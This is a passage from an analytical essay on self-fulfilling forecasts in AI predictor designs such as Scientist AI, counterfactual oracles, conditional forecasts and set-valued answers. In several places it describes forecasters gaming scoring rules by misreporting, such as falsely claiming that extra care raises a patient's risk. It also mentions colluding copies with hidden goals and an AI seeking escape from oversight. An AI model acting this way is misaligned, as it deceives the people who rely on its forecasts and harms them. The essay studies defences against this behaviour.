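Consequence-invariance rules this out. Left and right are mirror images here, so the chance of a step right at position z must equal the chance of a step left at −z. If b(z) is the announced chance of a step right minus 1/2, then b(−z) = −b(z). The forecasts at −5 and 5 must therefore add up to 1, and the forecast at 0 must be 1/2:

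| Announced chance of a step right | At −5 | At 0 | At 5 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards 10 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | No |
| Steering towards 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Yes |
| Steering away from 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Yes |
| Not steering | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |

Steering towards 0 is allowed because it pushes equally hard from both sides, as Bengio and colleagues point out. They also describe a version that replaces the number line with a circle and uses a random starting point, so that no position is special and the Predictor cannot steer towards any of them. Both results depend on enough symmetries, and the first also assumes that every possible release was equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption P_n is 1/2 everywhere, so a Predictor that matched P_n exactly would not steer at all.

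Steering towards the centre may be harmful. If the centre is the status quo, an AI that keeps pulling things back to it prevents change. It also makes its own predictions easier, because a counter that stays near 0 is easier to predict than one that wanders. Heitzig cites a preference for predictable worlds as an example of a hidden goal that could emerge when a system chooses among fixed points. Consequence-invariant training does not reward this preference, but the symmetry in the random walk does not rule it out.

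The startup example is less symmetric than the counter example. Bengio and colleagues count swapping two fixed points of equal prior probability as a symmetry, but success and failure are not symmetric for the founder, because the forecasts that would come true do not lie symmetrically around 1/2. A Predictor that leans slightly towards success or failure might therefore not break any symmetry.

### How the Scaffold may choose

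When several forecasts would each come true, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the Scaffold. Under their Requirement 5.19, the Scaffold must choose by explicit, audited criteria. These may include accuracy on the original data, how closely each candidate satisfies the fixed-point condition, and the predicted probability of H, with the lowest preferred. They consider choosing the safer forecast compatible with their design because any agency is then in code that people can inspect rather than hidden in the Predictor.

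For the newspaper's bank, a Scaffold that counted a bank run as H would announce 0.1, the lowest of the true forecasts. This choice is benign and limited to one kind of outcome. For the founder, the same criteria may not settle which forecast to announce. All three forecasts satisfy the fixed-point condition exactly, past data need not favour any of them, and designers are unlikely to count a failed startup as H. The Scaffold therefore needs another rule, which the requirement does not specify.

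Fornasiere and colleagues, all five of whom also worked on the safety paper, suggest in a note that the predictor could instead choose without regard to consequences, for example by picking the least committal forecast. If that means the least certain one, the founder would hear 0.8, the unstable fixed point.

### Discretion and "handles"

Heitzig objects that any rule for picking among several true forecasts gives the system discretion, which a capable system could learn to use to bring about outcomes it prefers. Heitzig proposes announcing a set of probabilities by a fixed rule instead, so that the system has nothing to choose.

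The AI researcher Abram Demski made a similar point in a comment on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a forum post about an imaginary prediction machine. Demski wrote that a system that explicitly makes its predictions into fixed points has "handles" on the world, because selecting a self-fulfilling prophecy also selects a future. He added that its designers have to deal with those handles, even if only by choosing at random.

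A system without such handles can still end up steering what people do. Demski imagines someone who keeps asking the machine what they will do next and often does what it predicts. The machine comes to make the predictions that work best as suggestions, and the person's behaviour becomes more regular. The two settle into a pattern that nobody was trying to produce.

In Scientist AI, the handles are in the Scaffold, which is fixed code and cannot develop preferences. This seems to answer Heitzig, but the Scaffold chooses using the Predictor's answers, and small errors in those can change the choice completely. Suppose the Predictor reports every one of the founder's probabilities one percentage point too low. The Scaffold then misses the fixed points at 0.8 and 0.9 and finds only one, at about 0.08. After it announces 0.08, the founder's real chance is 0.09, whereas announcing 0.9 would have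 made it 0.9. The announcement is only one point off, so nobody has much reason to suspect a mistake.

This is a problem for the argument that serious harm requires large or coordinated errors. The Predictor's squared error on each of these questions is only 0.0001, but the founder's chance falls by about 80 percentage points. One founder's failure is not a catastrophe, but the same could happen with a question that matters more.

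The example does not show that a Predictor would exploit the Scaffold's choice. Over many questions, random errors would move outcomes in various directions without serving any goal. To serve one, the errors would have to push outcomes in a consistent direction, and nothing in consequence-invariant training would make them do so. If the training works as intended, I expect noise to be a bigger problem than manipulation. If it fails, perhaps because the Predictor has absorbed human goals from its data, the choice among fixed points would let those goals have large effects through errors too small to notice.

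### Whether it helps to put the choice in code

Putting the choice in the Scaffold has practical advantages. People can read the rule for choosing, test it on invented cases and compare it with a log of what the system released, which they cannot do with a preference spread across a trained model's parameters. The rule also stays the same when developers install a more capable Predictor, and somebody is responsible for having written it.

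But the system as a whole may be an agent. Bengio told Wiblin that an honest predictor can be turned into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then using the answers to decide what to do. A benign choice works the same way, except that the actions are announcements. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* warns that Scientist AI will have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI, which is more plausible for the whole system than for the Predictor alone.

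A benign choice is a weak form of agency because the Scaffold has few options. It can announce only forecasts that would come true, and most questions probably have just one. It has many more options if the code chooses among combinations of forecasts for many questions at once. A Scaffold that settles each question separately, without considering how the answer affects other questions, has far less room to pursue a plan.

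A reviewer who audits the rule "prefer the lower predicted harm" may have only one line of code to read, but the choice also depends on the trained model's predictions, which that audit does not check. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

Developers can also select for consequences when they choose the rule. Suppose a company tries five rules for choosing among true forecasts and keeps the one that brings back the most customers. Even though auditors can read the rule and the Predictor's training never used the results, the company has selected the system for its effect on customers, much as if it had kept the Predictor with the best record of bringing them back. The ban on selecting by consequences covers only the Predictor's training, so developers would need a similar ban for the Scaffold.

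### When the harm estimates are wrong

Choosing the forecast with the lowest estimated harm tends to select an underestimate, even if the Predictor is honest. Suppose every candidate has a real risk of 5%, and each estimate is equally likely to be two percentage points too low or too high. With one candidate, the estimate averages 5%. With two, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one estimate is 3%, so the chosen forecast's estimated risk averages 4%. With ten, the Scaffold almost always finds an estimate of 3%, although the real risk is still 5%.

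A Guardrail that uses the same Predictor would not catch this, because it would rely on the same low estimate. A separately trained Predictor could help if its errors were different. Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. A Scaffold that compares many candidates would need a larger margin than one that checks a single answer.

Errors about the forecasts that the Scaffold rejects are harder to discover. If it always announces a low chance of a bank run, nobody sees what would have followed a higher one. Heitzig lists this as an open question, since only the released forecast has an outcome to compare it with. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that evaluating such hypothetical answers accurately remains an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts affect events and adding the results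 to the training data. That could teach the Predictor how people generally react to forecasts, but it may not reveal how a particular bank's depositors would react.

The bound offers no protection here, because it does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power.

### Avoiding one harm and maximising good

Preferring less harm is a much narrower aim than announcing whichever true forecast has the best outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest an AI's escape from human oversight as one possible event for H. Most forecasts have no bearing on such an escape, so a rule about H would not affect them. An AI that maximised good, however, would have a preference on nearly every question. It would also have to compare different people's interests, such as Ana's success and Ben's.

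How narrow the harm rule is in practice depends on whether it works as a veto or a ranking. A veto removes any forecast that raises the risk by more than a set amount, then leaves the choice among the rest to a fixed default. A ranking picks the forecast with the lowest risk, however small the difference. Suppose a founder makes delivery drones, and the risk that somebody uses them in a serious attack is 100 in a million if the AI announces a 0.1 chance that she succeeds and 101 in a million if it announces 0.9. A ranking would pick 0.1, which would lower her chance of success by 80 percentage points to avoid a one-in-a-million risk that is probably smaller than the error in the estimate. A veto with a reasonable limit would allow both forecasts.

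Applied to thousands of founders, the ranking would hold back anyone whose success carried a slightly higher risk than their failure would. That could include many people working on new technology, even if the designers only meant to prevent attacks.

A ranking also makes mistakes in the definition of H more serious. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They add that H does not have to be perfect in their framework, because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis. But if the Scaffold ranks forecasts by H, the definition also affects what it announces. Suppose nervous depositors will run on one of two banks, and a forecast of either run would come true. If H mentions only the first bank, the Scaffold will always announce a run on the second, which will then happen.

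### Gradual steering towards outcomes nobody named

The bound applies to one event H at a time. A Predictor counts as dangerous only if it makes that event more likely, so a system could change many other outcomes without counting as dangerous.

Suppose the Scaffold always announces the highest figure that would come true, and people tend to ask how likely software firms are to succeed but how likely farms are to fail. If both have the same response function as the startup, software founders hear a 90% chance of success and farmers hear a 90% chance of failure. Over several years, software firms would grow and farms would close. The Predictor would be honest, the rule would be explicit and every forecast would come true, but the bound would not apply unless somebody had named this outcome as harmful.

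Small effects can add up even when the designers have named the right harm. Suppose the Guardrail blocks any release that raises the log-odds of H by 0.01 or more, and each release raises them by 0.009. If the effects add, a thousand releases raise the log-odds by 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,100. A risk of one in a million becomes about 0.8%, although every release passed the check. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget that limits the combined effect of all releases. Their safety argument depends on the further assumption that the honest posterior, used behind the Guardrail, keeps the total increase below A_safe.

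Designers could try to name gradual steering itself as a harm. One of the events Bengio and colleagues propose is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a set threshold. A slow shift from thousands of farms to thousands of software firms would not cross that threshold.

A broader definition of agency could include any change from what would have happened without the AI. But the founder's chance of success without a forecast is 0.4, and no true forecast keeps it there, so every announcement would count. The AI could keep a whole industry's average at 0.4 by announcing 0.9 to three of every eight founders and 0.1 to the other five, but something would still have to determine which three heard the better forecast.

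## Ways to take the choice away from the predictor

Even a rule that balances good forecasts against bad ones has to settle which founders get which. Several researchers have therefore tried to design predictors that have nothing to settle. The main designs would do the following for the startup founder, whose chance is 0.4 if the AI stays silent and 0.9 after the benign choice:

| Design | What investors hear | Her actual chance afterwards | What decides it |
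|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual forecast | 0.4 | 0.31, if they treat it as an ordinary forecast | The baseline |
| Conditional forecasts | One figure for each possible investment | Depends on what they invest | The investors |
| Menu | 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.9 if they all settle on it, 0.42 to 0.54 if they average the figures | The investors |
| Smallest consistent set | Roughly 0.1 to 0.4 | About 0.22 | A fixed rule and the baseline |
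| Even-handed set | 0.1 to 0.9 | About 0.41 | A fixed rule |

### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) pessimistically assumes that the AI is extremely intelligent, wants to escape human control, and can find an answer that would get people to release it. The paper proposes a "counterfactual oracle", which has no reason to give such an answer.

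After the AI answers a question, a random draw determines what happens next. Usually the developers switch the AI off with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Perhaps one time in a hundred, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automated system waits for the event, grades the answer with a proper scoring rule and rewards the AI. Since the AI can earn a reward only when its answer stays hidden, it does best by reporting what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

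*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives an example of what this prevents. A respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors lose confidence, and the company does go bankrupt. A counterfactual oracle would gain nothing from that prediction, because investors never see the answers it is rewarded for.

Armstrong and O'Rourke used a small neural network to test the design on 26 invented companies, which made profits of 0 to 25 when nobody read the forecasts. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero only on unread forecasts. By the experiment's formula, even perfect forecasts of the profits companies would make if nobody read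 them have an average squared error of about 19 once people do. For the company in the example, the only forecast that would come true after being read is 10.5.

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual forecast describes a world in which nobody reads it, and anyone who reads it knows that this premise is false. In the founder's case, the AI announces 0.4 without choosing among the true forecasts. If investors react as they would to any other forecast, her chance falls to 0.31, which is lower than if the AI had said nothing.

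Repeating the question makes this worse. If she asks again after the investors have reacted, the AI announces 0.31, her chance if nobody reads the second answer. If investors always react to the latest figure in the same way, repeated counterfactual forecasts lead to 0.1, just as repeated correction does.

The AI could explain that 0.4 is the chance she would have had without a forecast. That statement is true, and investors who understand it might not mark her down. But they still wouldn't know her current chance, which is what they wanted to find out.

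The design suits warnings much better. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. If the founder asks what could ruin her company, "a 30% chance of a serious data breach if nobody acts on this" is the right kind of answer, because she can act on it and make the breach less likely.

Creating a world without a forecast is also harder than it sounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after hiding one oracle's answer, people must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first might anticipate this and forecast what happens after people read the second one's answer. If investors consult several AIs and one AI's answer is hidden, they still see the others' answers, which may already have determined which of the founder's self-fulfilling forecasts comes true.

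*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* includes counterfactual questions in its plan for Scientist AI, but warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could seem valid. The AI might then regain some of the freedom to choose an answer, which the design was meant to remove. The plan adds a second copy of the AI to check whether releasing the answer would do harm. In the founder's case, that copy could predict that announcing 0.4 would lower her chance and recommend withholding the forecast.

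Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the AI to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. Unlike the first design, it lets people read the answer that earns the reward. A short list may stop an AI from persuading people to release it, but it does little about self-fulfilling forecasts. If the list contains only "likely to succeed" and "likely to fail", the AI can still determine the founder's future by choosing which one to announce. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge this limit and say that the worst questions for this design are those where naming a possibility makes it likely.

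### Forecasting the result of each action

A forecast affects the founder mainly through what people do after reading it. The AI could therefore forecast the result of each possible reaction and let people decide. It might tell investors that her chance is 0.9 if they put in $2 million and 0.1 if they put in $200,000. The investors then choose the amount, and each figure has only one correct value.

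Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when this succeeds. In their example, policymakers order social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many COVID-19 cases above one half, and the order prevents the cases. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads to few cases and a low one leads to many. But a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the policymakers do.

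The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action it mentions. If the founder's staff also work harder after reading a forecast of 0.9, the AI has to specify their effort as well as the investment. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast can influence the outcome in some other way, there may be no correct conditional forecast.

Hudson compares choosing from an action list that is too coarse to choosing between restaurants without saying what you would order. A forecaster could still steer the diner to a cheap dish by predicting that they will not enjoy the meal. Longer lists reduce this influence and can still be searched quickly. A decision-maker can find the best of 1,000 actions in ten rounds by comparing two halves of the list, keeping the better half and repeating.

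### Why one forecaster can still steer the decision

Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to cheat. Suppose the founder can launch under plan A, which would succeed half the time, or plan B, which would succeed a quarter of the time. She will choose whichever plan the AI rates higher. If the AI honestly reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, she picks A, and the AI's expected squared error is 0.25. If it lowers its forecast for A to 0.2, she picks B, and its expected squared error falls to about 0.19. The AI also looks honest, because its forecast for B is correct and nobody tests its forecast for A.

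In Hudson's intensive care example, an AI maximizing its score would correctly report that a patient has a 90% risk of death without extra care, but falsely report that extra care would raise the risk. The doctors would then withhold care that would have cut the risk to 20%. The AI would do this because the patient's outcome is easier to predict at a 90% risk than at a 20% risk, not because it is aiming for the patient's death.

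Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule fully solves this problem for a single forecaster if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. One way around their result is to choose actions partly at random, so that every forecast might be tested. But then every action must have some chance of being taken, including withholding care from patients who would die without it.

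Another way is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out. Boeken and colleagues add a small score for accuracy to such a reward. In the founder's case, plan A raises her chance of success by 0.25, so if the accuracy score is worth less than 0.25, the AI could never increase its total reward by steering her towards B. But this gives the AI a stake in her success, which a system that only predicts is supposed to lack.

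### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters and scores them against one another. With two, each one's score is its accuracy minus the other's, so the scores add up to zero. If one steers the founder to an easier question, that question is easier for both, so the gain cancels out.

The founder also needs a rule for when the AIs disagree. Under the rule Hudson first called "optimistic", she takes the more favourable forecast for each plan and chooses the plan that looks better on those forecasts. Suppose the first AI reports 0.2 for plan A and the second reports the true probability, 0.5. She uses the 0.5 and chooses A. The first AI's expected squared error is 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the first loses the contest by 0.09. If both had reported 0.2, either could have gained 0.09 by reporting 0.5 instead.

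Exaggeration also fails. If the first AI reports 0.6 for plan B, the decision-maker chooses B, but the second AI can honestly report 0.25 and outscore the first by about 0.12. Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its report, both are honest about the best action and the decision-maker chooses it. Among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can give that guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

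Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the probability of each outcome after each action, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with better predicted results. The training deliberately rewarded forecasters for influencing the decision. Forecasters without a competitor became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results then stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept rising.

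In a second experiment, Hudson began with a forecaster that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same network removed more of the steering, and did so faster, than simply taking away the reward for it. Competition between identical copies did about as well as taking away the reward.

The simulations are small, and the proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Zero-sum scoring can also fail when AIs have hidden goals. If both forecasters report 0.2 for plan A, each scores zero, as they would if both had been honest. One of them could score higher by telling the truth, but two copies that both wanted plan B could mislead the founder together without lowering either one's score. Zero-sum scoring removes one reward for steering the founder's choice, so it helps most when the forecasters have no other reason to steer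 it.

Conditional forecasts work best when one person makes the decision. The founder can choose between plans A and B herself. But reading that a total investment of $2 million would give her a 0.9 chance doesn't let her hundred investors choose that total together, because each still has to guess what the others will do.

### Publishing every true forecast

The AI could instead publish all the fixed points and what each would lead to. It would tell investors that a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would come true if everyone acted on it. It could add that 0.8 is precarious, and that her chance without a forecast was 0.4. Nothing in this menu is false, and the AI recommends none of the figures.

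The menu works well for a single person. The student with the entrance examination would read that she has a 0.7 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.1 chance if she does not, so she would study. She would make the choice herself and learn more than a single forecast would have told her.

The investors are in a harder position, because they can't tell from the menu which figure the others will act on. Suppose they give the three figures equal weight and act as if the AI had announced the average, 0.6. The founder's chance is then 0.54. If they leave out the precarious 0.8, the average is 0.5 and her chance is 0.42. Neither 0.54 nor 0.42 was on the menu, although each forecast that was on it would have come true if everyone had acted on it.

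An investor could then ask what will happen now that everybody has read the menu of forecasts. The answer would be another public forecast, which people would react to in turn. There might again be several forecasts that would come true if announced, and in that case the AI would still have to choose between them.

Investors might all settle on 0.9 because it is obviously best for them, and a public menu lets everyone see that the others know this too. But a shared interest is not always enough. Arifovic and Jiang's groups mostly withdrew in the version where nine in ten had to wait. A menu that lists both calm and a run might not give a bank's depositors the confidence in one another that a forecast of calm alone could.

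When interests conflict, the person with the most power over the outcome tends to choose from the menu. For Ana and Ben, who are competing for one investor, the AI would list two forecasts, one with 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben and the other with the reverse, and the investor would pick the winner. In the lending example, the bank would probably pick the forecast with a 30% risk of default over the one with 10%, because the higher interest rate earns it more. The borrowers would default just as often as if the AI had chosen that forecast for the bank's benefit.

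Borrowers or regulators who saw the menu would at least know that the bank had a choice, which a single accurate forecast would not show them. But this advantage depends on who receives the menu, and a bank has little reason to show it to its customers.

Menus also become too long to read as the number of questions grows. Twenty independent questions with two stable forecasts each need only forty entries, but if the questions affect one another, people may have to compare thousands of combinations. Somebody then has to shorten the list, and if the AI picks which ten combinations people see, it regains much of the choice it was supposed to give up.

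### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig also has the AI give several figures, but a mathematical rule determines which ones. The AI announces a set C of probabilities, such as everything from 0.1 to 0.4, and f(C) is the founder's actual chance after that announcement. If C contains only one figure p, f(C) is g(p). Announcing the empty set means refusing to answer, which leaves her chance at the baseline of 0.4.

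An obvious first requirement is that the announced set should contain her actual chance. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet it, and neither is smaller, so the AI would still have to choose between them. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but is uninformative.

Heitzig therefore asks for more. Readers may narrow an answer down. An investor who hears "0.1 to 0.4" might decide that the lower half is more realistic and act on that. An answer is *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the chances that could result from readers adopting some part of it:

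C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

This ensures that the set contains every chance that could result from people narrowing the answer down, and no others.

To find such sets, Heitzig defines an operator F that takes a set C of probabilities and collects the probabilities that would result from each of its subsets, including the empty set. C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C, so these sets are also fixed points, but of an operation on sets rather than single numbers. Adding probabilities to C creates new subsets and removes none, so F(C) never loses members.

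By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, that property is enough to guarantee a smallest fixed point. To prove this, let L be the intersection of all sets C for which F(C) lies inside C (the set of all probabilities is one). Since L lies inside each such C, F(L) lies inside F(C), and so inside C. This holds for every such C, so F(L) lies inside L. Applying F again shows that F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is itself one of the sets C. L therefore lies inside F(L), and the two are equal. Any other fixed point is also one of the sets C, so it contains L.

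The AI announces this smallest set. It has no discretion, because the rule and the function f determine the answer. If the forecast has no effect on events, the set contains only the ordinary probability. The wording of the question also doesn't matter, though it did under the default of always announcing the highest true forecast. If the question is how likely the founder is to fail, the answer is the same set with each probability subtracted from 1.

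### The founder's set

To calculate an answer, Heitzig has to assume how investors react to a range of figures. In the worked example, they react to its midpoint m as they would to a single forecast, but uncertainty pulls the result back towards 0.4. The wider the range w, the stronger the pull:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

This formula is invented, like the one for single forecasts. With it, one can build the smallest set from nothing:

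1. The empty set has only itself as a part, and silence leads to 0.40. The first set is therefore {0.40}.
2. Announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31, so the second set is {0.40, 0.31}.
3. Announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.40 together leads to 0.27. The third set is {0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23}.

The set keeps gaining lower values, which approach 0.1 but never reach it. Heitzig therefore allows only closed sets, which include the limits their members approach. On a fine grid of probabilities, the resulting set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the process starts from the baseline and no reaction along the way takes the founder above the threshold at 0.8.

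A set with scattered points is awkward to announce, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be unbroken intervals. The result is then simple if g is continuous and never falls, and if announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those that its individual figures would produce. The interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. For the founder, that fixed point is 0.1, so the AI announces "0.1 to 0.4". (The invented formula breaks the last condition for some very high ranges, but the interval comes out the same.)

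By the same formula, her chance after that announcement is about 0.22. That lies within the interval, so the answer is consistent, but it is roughly half the chance she would have had if the AI had said nothing.

Heitzig's even-handed alternative is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every true single forecast. For the founder, this is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90, which has a midpoint of 0.5 and a width of 0.8. Her chance afterwards is therefore 0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4, or about 0.41, which is almost the same as before.

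Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between true forecasts to audited code, which may, for example, choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig suggests replacing that step with a set-valued rule. The Predictor would estimate how people react to each possible announcement, and a fixed search would turn those estimates into a set. Heitzig acknowledges one difficulty with this, which is that the Scaffold releases a single output rather than a set.

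### What the designers still choose

Heitzig calls the choice between the smallest set and the even-handed one "a real modelling decision". The founder's chance is about 0.22 under one and 0.41 under the other. This decision is still safer than leaving each case to a capable AI, because people make it once, in public, without knowing which founders will ask, so it is hard to use against a particular person. But designers can estimate its average effect. If most founders start below the threshold, designers know that the smallest set will usually be discouraging.

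The baseline can matter even more. If the founder's chance without a forecast were 0.79, the interval would run from 0.10 to 0.79. If it were 0.81, the interval would run from 0.81 to 0.90. With the baseline in the reaction formula changed to match, her actual chance would be about 0.53 in the first case and 0.86 in the second, so a small error in estimating the baseline would change her chance a lot. Designers must also decide what "no forecast" means, since investors might never have heard of the AI, know that it refused to answer, or have already read another AI's forecast.

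The third decision is which kinds of sets to allow. In the worked example, closed sets and intervals give the same outcome, because the investors react only to the highest and lowest figures. But if an AI dropped the scattered points to make the closed set easier to read and announced "0.10 to 0.26", the founder's chance would fall to about 0.17.

The AI also has to predict how people would react to a great many announcements it will never make. With probabilities in whole percentage points, there are 101 possible figures and about 2.5 × 10^30 sets of them. Restricting answers to intervals reduces this to a manageable 5,151, but the AI could still observe the real reaction to only one of them each time it answered. If it predicted the other reactions wrongly, the fixed rule would produce the wrong set.

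Heitzig defends leaving 0.8 and 0.9 out of the smallest set by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline and keeps correcting will never reach them. That is true, but the founder did not ask for the forecast that repeated correction leads to. A forecast of 0.9 would have been just as accurate and far better for her. Heitzig's rule excludes it to keep the AI from choosing, but no option is neutral, and under this one she loses most of her chance of success.

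How well the same rule works at a bank depends on how many of the ten depositors would withdraw without a forecast. If two would, correction leads to calm. The AI announces "between zero and two withdrawals", and everyone does best by waiting. If five would, the AI announces "between five and ten", and everyone runs. The even-handed answer, "between zero and ten", would not start the run by itself, but it would give frightened depositors no reason to stay. The rule forbids the AI from announcing calm, which could have stopped the run.

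The even-handed answer also lets people choose. Strong self-consistency allows readers to narrow the set, so if all the investors who hear "0.1 to 0.9" settle on 0.9, the founder's chance is 0.9. She could put "up to 90%" at the top of her pitch, while a competitor tells the same investors that the AI gave her as little as 10%. Both would be quoting the AI accurately, and her chance would depend on whom the investors believed.
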